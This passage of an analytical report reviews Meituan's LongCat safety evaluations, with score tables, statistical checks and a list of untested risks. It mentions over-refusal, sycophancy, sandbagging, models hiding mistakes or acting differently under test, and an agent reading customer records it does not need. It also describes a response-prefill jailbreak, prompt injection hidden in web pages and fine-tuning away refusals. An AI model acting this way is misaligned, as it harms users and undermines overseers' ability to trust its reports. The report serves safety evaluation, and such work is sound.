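The three American models took the top three places on both tests, with GPT-5-Thinking first on each. Meituan therefore found the same three models best at following instructions and helping users, but worst at handling Harmful and Misinformation queries. Seven models are too few to prove a trade-off, but this is the pattern one would expect if the safety test penalised attempts to help.

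Neither benchmark shows whether a model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. A model could follow every formatting instruction and still hide a mistake from its user, or behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers test for such behaviour by giving a model a reason to lie or an opportunity to cheat and checking what it does, but Meituan reports no such tests.

### What Meituan did not test

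Good scores in four categories do not reliably predict how a model will do on other risks. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on nine measures of severe risk, and no model came first on more than two. DeepSeek-R1 ranked best on the measure of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but worst on two others.

The most obvious omission is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that does this can still get a perfect safety score, as one of OpenAI's early attempts did. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, including innocent questions that contain alarming words. China's standard requires services to answer any question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal or unhealthy content.

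Meituan doesn't report separate results for adversarial prompts either. Its test queries may include some, but a single average can't show how much they weaken the model's refusals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties, and tests of other models support this distinction. In the Huawei study of 32 open models, Li and colleagues wrote the opening words of the model's response so that it seemed to have already agreed to help. For ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, this raised the share of unsafe responses from 0.6 to 96.5 per cent. Anyone running LongCat-Flash-Thinking's weights can try this too, because they control the text the model continues.

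Meituan trained the model to use tools, and it scored 83.1 per cent on a telecoms customer service benchmark. But the safety categories describe content, and nothing suggests that the team tested whether the model would take harmful actions, such as sending fraudulent emails when asked or following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

The Criminal category may contain requests for help with biological weapons or computer attacks, but Meituan mentions neither. General refusal scores wouldn't be enough to show how the model handles such requests. Concordia AI found that only 15 per cent of the models it monitored refused more than 80 per cent of one set of harmful biology queries. A full assessment would also measure how much a model's help adds to what a person could do without it.

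Meituan's Misinformation category might detect a model that writes propaganda on request, but probably not one that misleads its user about its own actions, so honesty also needs its own test. In Concordia AI's monitoring, only four models scored above 80 on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 30 per cent scored below 50.

It is also unclear whether Meituan's graders read the chain of thought. The reward model for open-ended tasks didn't. If the graders didn't either, neither training nor testing covered harmful material in the reasoning. According to ChinAI, CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found sensitive content in 6 per cent of cases.

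Meituan tested only its own version of the weights, but anyone can retrain the model. A useful further test would be to fine-tune a copy, first on ordinary business data and then on examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and repeat the safety queries after each round. This would show whether customers might weaken the refusals by accident and how much effort it would take to remove them on purpose.

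## Changes from LongCat-Flash-Chat and in later LongCat reports

LongCat-Flash-Thinking failed far fewer of Meituan's safety queries than LongCat-Flash-Chat had three weeks earlier. Most of the improvement is probably real, but the LongCat team changed too much between the two models for the comparison to show what caused it. The team published much less about safety in its reports on two later models of the same size.

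### The Chat model's results

In the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, the team compared the Chat model with other models that answer without a long chain of thought:

| Model | Country | Harmful | Criminal | Misinformation | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | China | 83.98 | 91.24 | 81.72 | 93.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 82.79 | 87.83 | 83.17 | 98.80 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | China | 80.82 | 89.13 | 77.76 | 98.80 |
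| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | 66.56 | 87.58 | 54.91 | 100.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | US | 56.19 | 81.58 | 45.49 | 98.80 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 53.91 | 77.19 | 42.68 | 96.39 |

All figures are percentages. The team left the safety scores blank for a seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without giving a reason, although it listed that model's scores on every other test.

The team called its model outstanding at handling risks overall, "particularly in the domains of Harmful and Criminal". The model led those two categories by 1.2 and 2.1 points, but it came second in Misinformation and last in Privacy, which the team didn't mention. The team was more open about capabilities, acknowledging room for improvement in graduate-level science, very long inputs and basic coding.

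Three weeks later, *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* made a stronger claim, presenting the new scores as evidence of the model's "reliability in adhering to safety protocols". A pass rate on one set of queries can't establish such reliability. Meituan did not change the model card's Usage Considerations, so it recommended the same level of caution as before despite the higher scores.

Kimi K2, the Chinese exception to the national pattern, came last in Harmful, Criminal and Misinformation, behind both American models. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched DeepSeek in Criminal. Chinese and American models split more cleanly in the later test, partly because of which models Meituan included. That test covered only reasoning models, which ruled out Kimi K2. Meituan also left out Claude Sonnet 4, although it has a reasoning mode.

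### How much the scores rose

LongCat's scores rose in all four categories. Failure rates show the size of the change more clearly:

| Category | Chat score | Thinking score | Chat failures | Thinking failures | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83.98% | 93.7% | 16.0% | 6.3% | 61% |
| Criminal | 91.24% | 97.1% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 81.72% | 93.0% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 62% |
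| Privacy | 93.98% | 98.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 80% |

The Chat model would fail about 160 of every 1,000 queries like those in the Harmful category, and the Thinking model would fail about 63. The operator of a service that receives many such requests would notice the difference if they define failure as Meituan does.

The comparison assumes that the two tests were equally hard. The team says it followed the Chat model's evaluation, but not that it reused the queries. It says it "curated a substantial set of private test queries", which could mean the old set, a new one or a mixture. It may also have changed the grading.

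The rivals DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 appear in both tables, and their scores provide a rough check. DeepSeek-V3.1 is one model with two modes, so its scores come from the same weights with and without a long chain of thought. Qwen3's scores come from two separately trained versions.

| Change in points | LongCat | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 | −3.6 | +3.5 |
| Criminal | +5.9 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
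| Misinformation | +11.3 | −2.1 | +3.1 |
| Privacy | +4.8 | −2.6 | +1.2 |

On average, LongCat gained about 8 points on the second test, while Qwen3 gained about 3 and DeepSeek lost 1.6. If the second test had been much easier, both rivals should have gained too. The comparison also makes it less likely that LongCat's largest gain came from removing "hallucination" from the description of Misinformation, since dropping a hard type of query should have helped the other models as well.

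The check covers only two rival models, and a grading change that brought the test closer to Meituan's own policy could have raised LongCat's scores without raising theirs. Still, the simplest explanation is that LongCat-Flash-Thinking became better at giving the responses Meituan wanted.

The cause of these gains is harder to determine. DeepSeek's results suggest that switching on a chain of thought does not by itself produce such gains. The LongCat team also retrained its model, with a new classifier for sorting safety queries, further work on refusals and a different course of reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could a general shift towards refusing more often. Without over-refusal scores, readers can't tell from the two reports whether the model's judgement improved or it just became more cautious.

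### The Privacy scores and chance

Privacy shows the largest proportional fall in failures, but it is also the category where the evidence for a real change is weakest. The Chat model's Privacy score and those of its five rivals all fit a set of 83 queries:

- 78/83 = 93.98%
- 80/83 = 96.39%
- 82/83 = 98.80%
- 83/83 = 100%

Meituan does not give the test's size, so this is inferred from the decimals. If the inference is right and the later test was the same size, LongCat went from five failures to one.

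If the two models were equally likely to fail, a gap at least as large as five failures against one, with 83 queries each, would occur about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.2). Researchers usually want a probability below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

Fisher's test treats the two sets of queries as independent. If Meituan reused the same 83 queries, a paired test would be better, because it uses only the queries on which the two models' results differed. In the most favourable case, the Thinking model passed four of the five queries that the older model had failed, and failed no new ones. The p-value would then be 0.125, which is still not convincing.

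A set of 166 queries would also fit. LongCat's failures would then have fallen from ten to two, with a probability of about 0.04. But all six models would have to have failed an even number of queries, which is unlikely.

In the later table, DeepSeek's 96.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95.0 per cent do not fit the estimate, because neither corresponds to a whole number of passes out of 83. Perhaps Meituan changed the set, averaged several attempts, or left out queries to which a model gave no usable answer. Leaving out queries could explain both scores, since 76 passes out of 79 gives 96.2 per cent and 76 out of 80 gives 95.0 per cent.

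The scores in the other three categories don't indicate how many queries were used in the same way. But the gains are larger in absolute terms, and if each category had 200 queries, all three would be hard to attribute to chance.

### Instruction-following and helpfulness

While the safety scores rose, LongCat's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 89.65 to 86.9 per cent. The Chat model ranked first of seven on it, and the Thinking model ranked fifth when compared with mostly different models. Meituan labels the first figure "accuracy" and the second "strict prompt", so the scoring may have changed. But DeepSeek's score fell by only 0.4 points and Qwen3's rose by 0.8, so a stricter metric probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Reasoning training may have made LongCat slightly worse at following exact instructions.

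Arena-Hard scores are not comparable between the two reports. LongCat's score fell from 86.5 to 69.9, but Qwen3's also fell by 14 points and DeepSeek's by 27. Meituan labels the later figures "hard prompt gemini", which probably refers to a harder subset of prompts and a Gemini model as judge. The lower score is therefore not evidence that LongCat became less helpful as it became safer.

### LongCat-Flash-Omni

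The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (November 2025) describes Meituan's next large model, which handles speech, images and video as well as text. The team used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and some of the pairs concerned safety. The team also kept the penalty on drift that it had dropped for the Thinking model's specialists. Keeping this penalty should help to preserve existing refusals.

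The testing is much more limited. The team compared the new model's text performance with that of the Chat model and the same six rivals, reprinting many of the earlier scores, but left out the four safety categories.

This omission matters because other behaviour did change. In the team's own table, IFEval falls from 89.65 per cent for the Chat model to 82.44 for the Omni model, and COLLIE, another instruction-following test, falls from 57.10 to 45.69, although the team writes that the Omni model shows no loss of text ability. The Privacy, Criminal, Misinformation and Harmful scores would have given some indication of whether refusals had weakened too, and Meituan already had the earlier figures to compare them with.

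The only safety-related result comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that forms part of a larger test of spoken conversation. All six models in that comparison scored between 97 and 100 per cent. With scores this high and close together, the test can identify a model with almost no safeguards but does little to distinguish a good model from a very good one.

The Omni report, however, is the most informative of the series on stated limits. Trained speakers held 200 video conversations of about three minutes with each of eight systems. Ordinary users then rated how natural the conversations were, and experts looked for the causes of any problems. The team reports that its model interrupts people who pause, sometimes stutters, and misreads text and numbers. The experts judged its accuracy good in 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 65 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao.

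The team also found that the model tends to "over-agree with users' statements while overlooking relevant visual content". Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy, and it can be dangerous. If a user holds up a box of tablets, misnames the drug and asks about the dose, a model that goes by the user's statement instead of the label could give advice for the wrong medicine. Meituan presents this as an accuracy problem and plans to work on it, but doesn't discuss its safety implications.

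A quarter of the conversations were about emotional support. The experts assessed six qualities, including memory, relevance and whether the model sounded human, but not whether its support was safe. This was a missed opportunity, because Meituan had already recorded 50 suitable conversations with each system and LongCat-Flash-Chat did poorly on the mental-health questions in LiveSecBench.

### LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601

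The direct successor to LongCat-Flash-Thinking came out in January 2026. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* evaluates it on mathematics, web search, tool use, general reasoning and coding, but gives no safety scores, describes no refusal policy and has no section on limitations. The model may still have had safety training, since the team built on its earlier data and methods, but there are no published figures on whether it refuses as reliably as the September model.

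The gap matters more in the new model because it is designed to act more independently, and a model that can complete more tasks can also do more damage when it accepts a harmful one. The team trained it in tens of thousands of simulated environments covering more than 20 domains, each with at least 20 software tools. It scored 99.3 per cent on the telecoms customer service test, up from 83.1 for its predecessor, though the team changed the simulated customer between the two tests.

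The training mostly rewards results. For tool use, the team checked that its grading rules would accept any working sequence of tool calls as correct. This is sensible for teaching a model to solve problems in more than one way. But unless the rules for a task forbade it, a model could look through customer records it didn't need, complete a booking and still earn the full reward. The team did remove redundant and speculative actions from its coding examples, which may have discouraged some careless behaviour.

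The team emphasizes the model's "robustness", by which it means coping with accidental problems. It added two kinds of noise to the training: users who give vague or inconsistent instructions, and tools that fail or return partial results. Training with noise raised the score on a noisy version of VitaBench, Meituan's test of everyday service tasks, to 20.5 per cent, from 13.3 per cent with ordinary training. A model that recovers well from a failed booking tool may still obey a hidden instruction in a restaurant listing to send the user's phone number to a stranger. Meituan didn't report a test of whether the model resists such malicious instructions.

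The successor also has a "heavy thinking" mode, in which the model attempts a problem several times in parallel and a summary model combines the answers. This could affect refusals. If a model refuses a harmful request nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts complies is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. The summary model might then refuse, or it might base its answer on a compliant attempt. Meituan used separate reinforcement learning on the summary stage to improve the final answers, but reports only how the mode affects performance on reasoning and tool-use tasks.
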